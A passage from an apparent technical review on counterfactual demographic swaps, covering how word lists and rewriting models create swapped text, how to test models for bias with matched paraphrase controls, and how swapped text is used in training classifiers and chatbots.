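A list also suits audits that others must repeat, because the same list and program will produce the same pairs next year. A company may change or withdraw the model behind a rewriting service. Models can also give different answers to the same input, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. For that reason, Young and Matthews ran 500 patient descriptions twice through the model under test, even though they had used fixed swaps. A tester who prefers a rewriting model can avoid part of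 this problem by generating the texts once, checking them and publishing the file with the prompt and model version.

A rewriting model is more useful than a word list for long natural texts, particularly those that mention several people, contain indirect clues to identity or use terms with other meanings. It also helps when nobody has a good list. Görge and colleagues had GPT-4.1 propose gendered words and selected 324 frequent pairs for a person to review. The model saved much of the work of finding terms, but the reviewer kept only 142 of those pairs. The rejected words included "manager", as ambiguous, and "manageress", as archaic, a pair that has caused trouble in many earlier lists.

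The two methods can also divide the work on a single text. Dorner and colleagues made some of their pairs by swapping words with a list and then asking GPT-3 to "Fix grammatical errors and logical inconsistencies". A practical version of this approach has five steps:

1. Use a list to find and replace identity terms, and keep a record of each change.
2. Send a text to the rewriting model only if it fails a check or contains something the list cannot handle, such as a second person or a religious building.
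3. Tell the model which person to change and which group to use, and ask it to leave spelling, tone and everyone else alone.
4. Compare the new text with the original word by word, and have someone read every change that the list did not make.
5. Have the model rewrite the original once more without changing the group, so that a tester can measure the effect of rewriting by itself.

The comparison in step 4 doesn't need a language model. It would have flagged the spelling correction of "schocking", the extra "man" in "old man" and the switch from Qatar to the Supreme Court.

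## Reading a fairness test run on swapped text

The tester runs the system on both versions of each text and counts the answers that change. The simplest rule is to treat every change as bias. Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used this rule on three small language models that rated texts as positive, negative or neutral. They put descriptions of a person's race, gender, sexual orientation or age in front of the texts, and up to a third of the tests failed. But a description also makes the text longer and gives it a new opening, so a model that reacts to any added words would fail too.

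Swapping words raises the same doubt, because it alters the wording along with the group. Yang and colleagues measured how much the wording matters. They took 919 diagnosis questions from a medical benchmark, leaving out those in which gender was clinically relevant. Two versions of the model DeepSeek-R1 answered each question as written, with the patient's gender swapped, and with one sentence slightly paraphrased. These are the numbers of answers that differed from the original answer, calculated from the published percentages:

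| Model size | Changed by gender swap | Changed by paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 137 (14.9%) | 130 (14.1%) | 7 |
| 70 billion parameters | 68 (7.4%) | 55 (6.0%) | 13 |

Swapping gender terms changed 137 diagnoses, but a harmless rewording changed 130, and chance could easily explain the difference. The 137 changes are therefore not strong evidence of gender bias. For the larger model, the swap changed 68 diagnoses, 13 more than the rewording did, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.038). Gender probably did affect that model, but much less than the 68 changes suggest.

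### Matching the control edit to the swap

A control edit changes the same text in a way that should not affect the answer. It has to be about as large as the swap. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased one medical question, the flip rate was 6% with 5% of the tokens changed and 14% with 60% changed. Comparing a one-word swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless.

To match the paraphrase to the swap, their program measures what share of a text's tokens the swap changes, then prompts a language model for a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. It tries up to 50 times and, if no attempt is close enough, normally keeps the nearest one that changes less than the swap. In one patient's message of 58 tokens, the gender swap changed one token, so the paraphrase did too, turning "somewhat intense ache" into "fairly intense ache".

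Each text now has its own control. If pᵢ is the original, pᵢ′ the swapped version and pᵢ″ the paraphrase, then

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″),

where d measures how far the model's probabilities for the possible answers moved. A paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is above zero. Pairing helps because some questions are close calls that almost any edit would tip. Such a question raises both terms, and much of its effect cancels out.

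Yang and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence for d, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. If a swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the divergence is about 0.02. This shift would not affect the flip rate, because the answer is still "yes".

Testers cannot see these probabilities for many commercial models, but they can still compare flip rates by resampling. Yang and colleagues drew 919 questions at random from their 919, with repeats, keeping each question's swap and paraphrase together, and did this 10,000 times. The swap's flip rate was no higher than the paraphrase's in 27% of the samples for the smaller model and 4% for the larger one.

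They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions about care. An earlier study had used it to conclude that models react to a patient's gender and writing style. The reanalysis covered four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases and adding expressive language. With three questions, two models and five measures, this made 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for expressive language and the smaller model, so the reanalysis found no significant effect of gender.

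This does not prove that the models ignore gender. A sample of 100 patients can reveal only fairly large effects, and on one question the smaller model's answer was "yes" for 99 of them, so the flip rate could hardly vary. Paraphrases may also alter the meaning slightly, so a real effect has to be larger to be detected.

A control edit can be as simple as changing punctuation or one synonym. *When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 300 pairs of texts that differed only in this way, and about 5% of the decisions changed. Swapping names and other demographic details changed an average of 2.2% of decisions across 11 recent models, no more than the trivial edits did. But a single baseline may not suit every model. Three of the models changed only 1.1% to 1.3% of their decisions in the whole study, which also varied people's credentials and the framing of facts. For these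 models, treating changes of up to 5% as noise could hide a real effect.

### Which way the answers move

Two models with similar flip rates can differ in whether their changes go mostly against one group, so a tester who looks only at flip rates can misjudge which model is more biased. In Young and Matthews' test of emergency ratings, swapping gender and name changed 12.0% of DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings, and in those cases the woman got the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. The swap changed slightly more of Mistral-Small-3.2's ratings, 12.7%, but the woman got the less urgent rating in about 570 cases and the man in about 620, a difference that chance could explain.

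Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why the flip rate is such a blunt measure. Many models give varying answers to an unchanged text. Suppose that a model says "yes" with probability p for one version of a case and q for the other. If the tester runs each version once, then

expected flip rate = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The first part is the average rate at which the model's output would change if the tester reran each version. The group's effect, q − p, adds only its square, (q − p)², to that rate.

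In an invented example, a model recommends a strong painkiller to a woman with probability 0.3 and to an otherwise identical man with probability 0.4. Two runs of the woman's case give different answers 42% of the time, and two runs of the man's case do so 48% of the time, an average of 45%. One run of each case gives different answers 46% of the time, so the ten-point gap in treatment raises the flip rate by only one point.

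The direction of the changes shows the gap clearly. In 1,000 such cases, the tester should expect about 280 in which only the man gets the painkiller and 180 in which only the woman does. The exact McNemar test compares these two counts. If gender made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 280 to 180 would be extremely rare.

Models differ greatly in how often their answers change when the same text is run again. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reran unchanged medical cases on six models, the average rate of disagreement between runs ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature to 0 eliminated the disagreement in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but not in one they used through an online service. When Young and Matthews repeated 500 patient descriptions, Gemini-3-Flash changed only two of its ratings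 (0.4%). DeepSeek-V3.1 was much less consistent, so each model needs its own rerun on unchanged text.

Rerunning the model on unchanged text is a weaker control than paraphrasing the text, because it accounts for randomness in the model but not for the effect of editing the text at all. In the MedPerturb data, Yang and colleagues found 14 combinations of edit, question and model in which the answers changed more than they did on a rerun. Only two of the 14 also showed a larger change than paraphrasing produced on any measure.

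Their clearest finding of bias came from a test that took direction into account. Two Qwen3 models read 4,472 biographies, half of women and half of men, and had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. The researchers fitted

Δᵢ = β · dᵢ + εᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the difference in the log-odds of "professor" between the swapped biography and its paraphrase, and dᵢ is +1 for a swap to a woman and −1 for a swap to a man. For both models β was about −0.5, so making the person a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. If the model had been evenly divided, the probability would fall from 50% to 38%. But the models were nearly always far more certain than that. In the larger one, the swap therefore changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 31 biographies.

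A test that ignores the direction of changes can also miss a consistent preference. Yang and colleagues reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model recommends for or against something a person wants. Changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in the larger model, multiplying the odds by 2.7. Yet neither this nor any of the 13 other demographic changes differed significantly from a matched paraphrase. These tests compared only the size of the changes in the answers. Paraphrases that raise some answers and lower others could produce changes just as large with no average shift, so the model may still have a consistent preference.

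### How faulty swaps create or hide bias

A paraphrase is a valid control only if the swapped text is equally well written. A language model's paraphrase is normally fluent, but a word list may turn "her teacher praised her" into "him teacher praised him". Comparing the two then measures the tested model's response to bad grammar as well as to gender.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that errors in a text can make a model look biased. The researchers gave models 3,822 passages, each about two people, and a question such as "Who lacked the stamina?" The models had to choose the person the passage supported as the answer, or "neither". When about 30% of the words contained typing errors, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer from "neither" to one of the people in 240 cases, and from a person to "neither" in only two. For GPT-5.4, the numbers were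 30 and 24. Typing errors differ from wrong pronouns, and few swaps damage a text this much, but the result suggests that errors can push a weaker model's answers in a consistent direction.

In this invented example, a tester has 1,000 pairs, and a fluent paraphrase changes 6% of the model's answers. In the first two rows, gender has no effect of its own, so a sound swap also changes 6%. In the last two, the model is biased and a sound swap changes 10%. An ungrammatical swap changes 36%, and a swap that leaves the text as it was changes none.

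| Invented case | Changed by swap | Changed by paraphrase | Apparent effect of gender | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, all swaps sound | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No bias, 100 swaps ungrammatical | 54 + 36 = 90 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Bias, all swaps sound | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Bias, 400 texts left unchanged | 60 + 0 = 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

In the second row, an unbiased model appears biased, and the apparent bias would probably be statistically significant. In the fourth row, a biased model passes because the word list lacked the identity terms in 400 texts. The tester can recover the effect by dropping those texts from both columns, which leaves 600. The swap changed 60 of those 600 answers (10%), and the paraphrase changed 36 (6%).

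Real errors may have a much smaller effect, as they seem to have had in Souani and colleagues' data.

Swapping errors can still look like bias when a test counts the direction of the changes. If all the originals are about women, every damaged text is about a man, and a model that marks down bad grammar will seem biased against men. Starting with equal numbers of texts about women and men, as Yang and colleagues did with the biographies, helps. A bias in favor of men then shows up whichever version came first, whereas lower scores for edited text count against men in one half of the data and against women in the other. These lower scores cancel out only if errors are equally common in both halves, and in English they are not, because "her" is harder to swap correctly than "him".

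It is best to repair the swap. If that is impossible, the tester can put a similar mistake into the original, such as "She teacher praised her", and see how much the answer changes when the gender stays the same.

### FairPair

Chatbots pose a further problem because their answers are texts that a person or program has to score. *FairPair* (Dwivedi-Yu, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that describes a white man as bigoted. Changing only "white" to "black" made a toxicity classifier rate the sentence 43% more likely to be an insult. A tester who uses such a classifier to compare a chatbot's answers about two groups will measure the classifier's bias along with the chatbot's.

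FairPair avoids this by comparing two texts about the same person:

1. Have the model continue "John is a computer scientist."
2. Have it continue "Jane is a computer scientist."
3. In John's continuation, change "John" to "Jane" and "his" to "her".
4. Compare this text with the one the model wrote about Jane.

In Dwivedi-Yu's illustration, John is a professor at MIT with numerous publications, while Jane likes going to the movies and eating healthily. After step 3, both texts are about Jane, so any difference between them comes from the content the model generated.

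Even two continuations of the same prompt will differ, so the method collects many for each person. Let B be the average difference between a text written about John, now renamed, and one written about Jane. Let V₁ be the average difference between two of the renamed John texts, and V₂ between two of the Jane texts. Then

F = B² / (V₁ · V₂).

If F is 1, the two sets differ no more than texts within a set do. A higher value suggests the model writes differently about John and Jane.

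Dwivedi-Yu tested six models, all now obsolete, with prompts about people's occupations. F ranged from 1.00 to 1.09. InstructGPT, an early relative of ChatGPT, had the highest value, in a comparison of how positive the texts sounded. In that comparison, B was 0.192, V₁ was 0.163 and V₂ was 0.208, so F = 0.192² / (0.163 × 0.208) = 1.09. The texts about John more often mentioned skill at work, money and technology, and those about Jane more often mentioned family, hobbies and kindness.

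FairPair also depends on accurate swaps. Only John's continuations are swapped, so any error in a swap adds to B and looks like bias. Dwivedi-Yu had GPT-3.5 make the swaps and discarded those with the wrong opening, a leftover "John" or too many altered words. Between 97.8% and 99.7% passed, depending on the model. Yet one swap the paper presents as correct changes "you forget something" to "you don't forget something". When F is only 1.02, a few such errors could matter. A tester can check for this by also running the comparison in reverse, with Jane's continuations changed to be about John.

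### What to report

A flip rate means little to readers who do not know how the tester made the swaps. The report should therefore include the complete word list with its version number, the rules for pronouns and names, and any prompt given to a rewriting model.

A report of the test should also give the error rate found by reading a sample of the swapped text, broken down by kind of swap. It should count broken sentences and missed terms separately, because broken sentences tend to inflate the measured bias and missed terms tend to hide it.

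The results should also describe the control edit, including how many words it changed compared with the swap. Its flip rate should appear next to the swap's, along with the number of changes in each direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting each type of decision separately, next to how often the model's own answers conflict on that decision. For their main model, this rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care but 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs.

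Differences in prompt wording can also look like demographic effects. In a pilot study, Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the instruction for the reference patient but not for the others, so they had to disregard two comparisons that seemed to show a demographic effect in three of four cases.

Readers need to know how many pairs the tester excluded, for what reasons and from which groups. *BTC-SAM* (2025), a method for generating tests of sentiment classifiers, reports that automatic filters removed 1,279 test cases, or 17.61%, and that two of its authors removed 635 more by hand. The tester should set the rules for exclusion before seeing the system's answers, or disclose any later changes. Young and Matthews, for instance, report that they revised one of their hypotheses after seeing results from the first two models.

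Two sentences could report these details for the second row of the invented table: "The swap changed 90 of 1,000 answers, and a matched paraphrase changed 60. Readers found grammatical errors in 100 of the swapped texts, and among the other 900 pairs the swap and the paraphrase each changed 54 answers."

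## Training a model on swapped text

A faulty swap such as "him teacher" can distort a test result, but in training it is one example among thousands, and how the finished model treats ordinary text matters more. Some faulty swaps still reduce bias when used in training, while others leave it in place.

### Masking, copying and pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three ways to make a toxicity classifier less sensitive to identity terms. All three applied a list of 35 terms without regard to context, and the researchers held back 15 other terms to test whether the effect would extend to them.

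- **Masking** replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier cannot tell "gay" from "straight".
- **Augmentation** adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data, with the original labels.
- **Logit pairing** adds a penalty when the classifier scores a comment and its swapped version differently.

Logit pairing minimises the loss

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|,

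where both sums run over the training comments. J is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, f(x) is the predicted probability that comment x is toxic, and y is its label. The second sum averages over randomly swapped versions x′, though in practice the program draws just one for each comment. The logit g(x) is the log-odds of f(x), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a classifier gives two versions 98% and 2%, their logits are 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair adds 7.8λ to the loss.

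The table shows the average difference in score between a non-toxic text and its swapped versions:

| Method | Forum comments, training terms | Template sentences, training terms | Forum comments, held-out terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.084 |
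| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

Augmentation barely helped on the forum comments and widened the gap on the template sentences. It lowered the score of "Some people are gay" only from 98% to 82%. The strongest pairing lowered it to 14%, the same score as "Some people are straight".

One possible reason is that a few random copies weaken an association without removing it. Suppose each of 35 terms appears in 100 comments, and 60% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, compared with 10% of the comments with any other term. If every comment gets one copy with a different random term, "gay" will appear in its 100 original comments and in about 100 copies, about 10 of them toxic. The toxic share for "gay" falls from 60% to 35%, which is more than three times the share for any other term. With only two terms, one copy of each comment would give both terms the same toxic share.

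Masking doesn't change terms outside the list, so the classifier can treat them differently from listed ones. The list included "Jewish" but held out "Christian". The masked classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" 61% and "Some people are Christian" 16%, a wider gap than the untreated classifier's 28% and 4%. Logit pairing gave the two sentences 13% and 14%, but its average gap on held-out terms remained large.

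None of the methods noticeably reduced overall performance. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every model. But with strong pairing (λ = 5), the average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112, while the difference in the share of harmless comments passed fell from 0.084 to 0.041. With λ = 0.05, both differences fell slightly, so a weak penalty may suit a moderator better than a strong one.

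Logit pairing can work even when a swap makes no sense. If a program turns "black coffee" into "gay coffee", the penalty still trains the classifier to score the two words alike, and neither phrase should count as toxic. The same swap would harm training in a task where the colour mattered. Pairing also harms training with asymmetric counterfactuals, where the two versions need different answers.

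Some researchers use the name "counterfactually augmented data" for edits that are meant to change the label. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport", and the label changes from sexist to not sexist. Replacing part of the training data with such edits lowered a sexism classifier's F1 score on familiar data from 0.84 to 0.81 but raised it on new data from 0.56 to 0.66. These edits teach a model what makes a sentence sexist, whereas augmentation for fairness teaches it to ignore identity terms. A program that copied the old label onto the sentence about AI would train the classifier on a wrong label.

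### FairFlow and corrected swaps

The closest test of whether correcting swaps improves training is FairFlow, by Tokpo and Calders. It produces swapped text in four steps.

1. Find the gendered words. The user supplies one pair, "she" and "he". A classifier learns how BERT represents these words in context, then picks out other words that it can confidently assign to one gender.
2. Generate counterparts. A reversible network re-encodes each word so that its gender sits in a few of the numbers that represent it. The program replaces these numbers with the other gender's average and converts the result back into a word.
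3. Swap the words and correct the text. ELECTRA, a model trained to recognise substituted words, flags improbable ones. The program blanks them out, and the language model BART fills the gaps.
4. Train a rewriter. BART learns from the original and corrected texts to produce the swapped version itself.

For example, the third step would blank out "duchesses" in "The men are duchesses". BART fills the gap using only the words around it, so it might produce "dukes" or something unrelated that fits. The step can therefore repair a sentence's grammar while losing part of its meaning.

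The automatic list from the second step includes "himself" and "herself", which the earlier list lacked. But it pairs "human" with "female" and "gentleman" with "ladies", so a person still needs to check it.

Tokpo and Calders trained BERT classifiers on text from different swapping methods. One task was to tell from a biography whether the person's occupation was dominated by men or by women. They deliberately unbalanced the training data, with women in only 12% of the examples of one class, and balanced the test data. They then measured the difference between women and men in the true positive rate, the share of positive cases that the classifier identifies correctly. A second task was to detect toxic online comments.

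| Training text | Gap, biographies | Accuracy, biographies | Perplexity, biographies | Gap, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.133 | 91.2% | 41.0 | 0.120 |
| Plain swaps, manual list | 0.055 | 92.5% | 43.5 | 0.010 |
| Rewriter trained on plain swaps | 0.051 | 92.6% | 47.6 | 0.025 |
| Rewriter trained on corrected swaps, manual list | 0.044 | 93.0% | 42.8 | 0.005 |
| Rewriter trained on corrected swaps, automatic list | 0.057 | 92.8% | 39.9 | 0.040 |

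Training on plain swaps removed more than half of the gap on biographies, even though the swapped text included errors such as "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". Corrected swaps from the same list reduced the gap a little further. Accuracy also rose, which makes sense because a classifier that relies on gender makes more mistakes when the test data are balanced.

Error correction alone cannot account for the difference between 0.055 and 0.044, because the second method also used a rewriter. The rewriter trained on plain swaps is a fairer comparison. Its gap was 0.051, so correction accounts for a difference of 0.007.

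The test set was also too small to settle such a difference. It had about 4,000 biographies, so about 1,000 women and 1,000 men belonged to the positive class. A difference of 0.007 corresponds to seven people in a thousand. If the classifier identified about 92% of each group, the 95% margin of error on each gap would be

1.96 × √(2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) = 0.024.

Every classifier classified the same biographies, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than this margin suggests. But retraining a classifier from a different random start would also change the result, and Tokpo and Calders give only one figure per method. The drop from 0.133 to 0.055 is still large enough to be convincing, but the order of the four swapping methods is uncertain.

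The results on comments are even less precise. The test set had only about 250 toxic comments for each gender, so the difference between 0.010 and 0.005 is about one comment. On a third task, which used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the classifier trained without swapped text had no measurable gap for swapping to reduce.

Text with lower perplexity did not reliably give a fairer classifier. The automatic list led to the lowest perplexity on biographies, below that of the original text, but also to the largest gap among the four swapping methods. The rewriter trained on plain swaps had the highest perplexity, but its gap was no larger than that of the plain swaps.

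That rewriter also copied errors from its training data. In a biography of a beauty queen, both the word list and the rewriter changed "she" to "he" but left the title "Miss Ukraine-Earth". The version trained on corrected swaps wrote "Mr Ukraine-Earth". Replacing a word list with a rewriting model therefore does not remove the list's errors if the model was trained on the list's output.

### Swaps that fail to change the group

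An earlier experiment by Tokpo and Calders (2023) seems at first to make a much stronger case for correction. Their full method, which also trained a rewriter on corrected swaps, reduced the gap on biographies from 0.105 to 0.043. The gap was 0.097 when they trained the rewriter on uncorrected swaps, and 0.162 when they also removed a component that checks whether the gender has changed.

But according to a separate classifier, these last two rewriters changed the gender in only 66% and 51% of texts, compared with 99% for the complete method. The 2024 rewriter also learned from uncorrected swaps, but it changed the gender in 98.7% of texts and its gap was 0.051. So the poor results in 2023 were probably due more to texts that kept their original gender than to awkward grammar.

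In the 2023 data, women made up 77% of the people in occupations dominated by women. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every biography lowers that share to 50%. If only half of the copies change, the share falls to 64%, so about half of the imbalance remains. The method should therefore lose much of its effect when many copies are unchanged, though this does not explain why the gap rose above its untreated level in one case.

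Plain swapping also did better than the complete method on one of the two data sets, online comments, where plain swaps with paired names left a gap of 0.021 and the complete method left 0.039. The comparison with uncorrected rewriters therefore does not mean that correction will always beat a simple list.

### Fine-tuning language models

Swapped text has also had mixed results in language models. Swapping paired names weakened stereotypes in word embeddings, and FairBERTa, trained from the start on altered text, did better than an ordinary model on two of three bias measures. Most developers, however, fine-tune a finished model, which means adapting it with much less text.

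Görge and colleagues fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on text after filtering out stereotypes and using swaps to balance the groups. The filtering and swapping reduced bias in the text, but the models did not consistently improve on bias benchmarks. Models learn from far more text in pretraining than in fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on a balanced sample may change their associations very little.

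According to the same study, researchers have often compared a model fine-tuned on swapped text with the same model before fine-tuning. This comparison is flawed because any difference could come from the extra training rather than the swaps. A proper control is the same model fine-tuned on the same text without swaps.

Swapped text can also make a model worse at predicting language. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* attributes this to swapped sentences that are too simple and too unlike the model's original training text. Its method swaps the gender terms, has Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrase each sentence with more context, and then filters out the texts the smaller model is most uncertain about. In tests on five models, the largest of them Llama-3.2-1B, the method reduced bias more than plain swapping did and preserved the models'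 ability to tell meaningful sentences from meaningless ones.

Rephrasing repairs mistakes, but it also adds detail and variety. Either change could help a model keep its language ability, so this result does not show that correcting the swaps helped. A test of correction alone would also rephrase the original sentences, so that both sets of text were equally detailed and varied and differed only in their swaps.

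### Training a chatbot to treat pairs alike

A chatbot has no single correct answer to copy, so developers usually train it with a reward model, a program that scores how good an answer is. Demir and colleagues studied the effects of this training with their pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They had built 1,636 pairs comparing Black and white people and 946 comparing women and men from public collections of user requests and health questions.

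The main experiment used only the pairs that call for the same response. Sorting the pairs before training avoids the problem Garg and colleagues had with asymmetric counterfactuals, if the labels are right.

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, adapted on 10,000 conversations that mention no people. They then trained it with a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to prefer those with above-average rewards. They found that this increased the differences between groups, partly because of the reward model.

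The reward model scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person rather than a Black person, or a man rather than a woman. This preference alone does no harm in training, because the method compares only answers to the same prompt, and adding 0.24 to all of them doesn't affect the comparison. But the reward model also scored an answer higher when it was paired with the prompt that had produced it, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus encourages the chatbot to tailor its answers to the group.

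The researchers tried four ways to counter this. Response matching, the one most like logit pairing, penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It worked well on questions with a fixed set of answers but poorly on longer responses, where small differences add up. If two answers have a 1% chance of diverging at each word, they have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of staying the same for 300 words. In one case, the answers about a male and a female "change management executive" began similarly, but the answer about the woman turned the job into one about gender inclusion.

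The most successful method compares rewards instead of words. Let x and x′ be the two prompts, y and y′ the answers to them, r the reward and τ a rule-based swap of gender or race words. The method adds a term that minimises

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E is the average over the model's answers. If x is about a woman and x′ about a man, the first part takes the answers about the man, changes their words to refer to a woman, and scores them under the woman's prompt. They should get the same average reward as the answers that the model wrote about the woman. Because the reward model scores both sets under one prompt, any general preference for that prompt cancels out. The second part does the same under the man's prompt.

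Three language models judged whether the answers gave equal advice, made equal assumptions about ability, used an equal tone and avoided unrequested remarks about the person's group. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored lowest on all four criteria, and the method with swapped answers scored highest overall. For example, when asked about finding a Medicare plan for a Black grandmother, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave advice about "culturally competent, patient-centered support", while for a white grandmother it gave general advice. After training with swapped answers, it gave similar practical advice for both.

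The methods slowed the growth of the bias, but none made the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. The judges' individual scores were noisy. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged only 0.26 to 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging scores over many answers reduces the effect of this noise.

In a separate experiment, the researchers added prompts for which the two groups need different answers and applied the fairness term only to the other pairs. The model still used relevant demographic information in its written answers. But on multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment, it did worse than after ordinary training. Its yes-or-no decisions also differed between groups as much as before, so the benefit seems to have been mainly in longer answers.

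The method that depended on the rule-based swap produced the best written answers despite the swap's errors, which is good evidence that an imperfect swap can be useful in training. Many answers address the user as "you" and contain nothing to swap, which limits the number of errors. Demir and colleagues did not compare their rules with a more accurate swap, so better rules might have improved the result.

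The errors could also affect how the model writes. If a bad swap lowers an answer's reward, the model can narrow the gap between the original and swapped rewards by using fewer gendered words, because the swap doesn't change an answer without them. Avoiding these words would be harmless in mortgage advice, but it would harm a story about two sisters.

### Random noise and repeated errors

Researchers sometimes test a fairness method's tolerance for bad counterfactuals by adding random noise to them. Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, where the task was to predict which of 28 professions a biography describes. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, sized to contain the right answer with a given probability. For one biography, the set might be "nurse, physician, dentist".

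Their method scores each profession for the original biography and for its counterfactual, averages the two scores, and keeps the professions whose average passes a threshold, all without retraining the classifier. If the counterfactuals are exact, both versions get the same set of professions. The researchers made the counterfactuals by changing the part of a text's numerical representation that indicates gender, so no words changed.

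To compare the sets for two versions, C and C′, they used

disparity = 1 − |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|,

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. If one version gets "nurse, physician, dentist" and the other "nurse, physician", the disparity is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

| Method | Exact counterfactuals | Noisy counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 0.199 | 0.199 |
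| Scores averaged over both versions | 0.000 | 0.109 |
| Classifier retrained on the average of both versions | 0.000 | 0.099 |

Noise removed about half of the benefit. The last row is the most relevant to training. The retrained classifier was about as sensitive to noise as the method that only averages scores.

These figures do not show how well training would tolerate a faulty word list. Guldogan and colleagues added independent random values with an average of zero, so the noise was not biased towards either gender or any profession. Such errors tend to cancel out over many training examples, whereas a word list makes the same mistake wherever the same construction appears, so adding examples does not remove the error.

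A repeated mistake can also hide exactly the examples that training needs. Suppose that a data set has 100 biographies of nurses, 80 of them women, and 100 of surgeons, 80 of them men. Each biography contains either "her patients" or "his patients". These are the numbers of biographies with "his patients" after a program adds swapped copies:

| Swaps of "her patients" | Nurses | Surgeons | Share who are nurses |
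|---|---|---|---|
| No copies added | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All correct | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Random errors in 10% of copies | 92 | 98 | 48% |
| Always changed to "him patients" | 20 | 80 | 20% |

With random errors, the data are still almost balanced. But if the program always writes "him patients", then "his patients" remains as strongly associated with surgeons as before. The model can learn that "him patients" usually indicates a nurse, but this is useless for real biographies of men, which do not contain the phrase. Other words, such as "he", may still be swapped correctly and weaken the stereotype, so the damage in practice would usually be smaller.

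Developers can look for this problem before training by counting how often common phrases occur with each label in the original and swapped text. If "her patients" was common in the original but the counts for "his patients" are the same in both versions, the program is probably producing the wrong pronoun.
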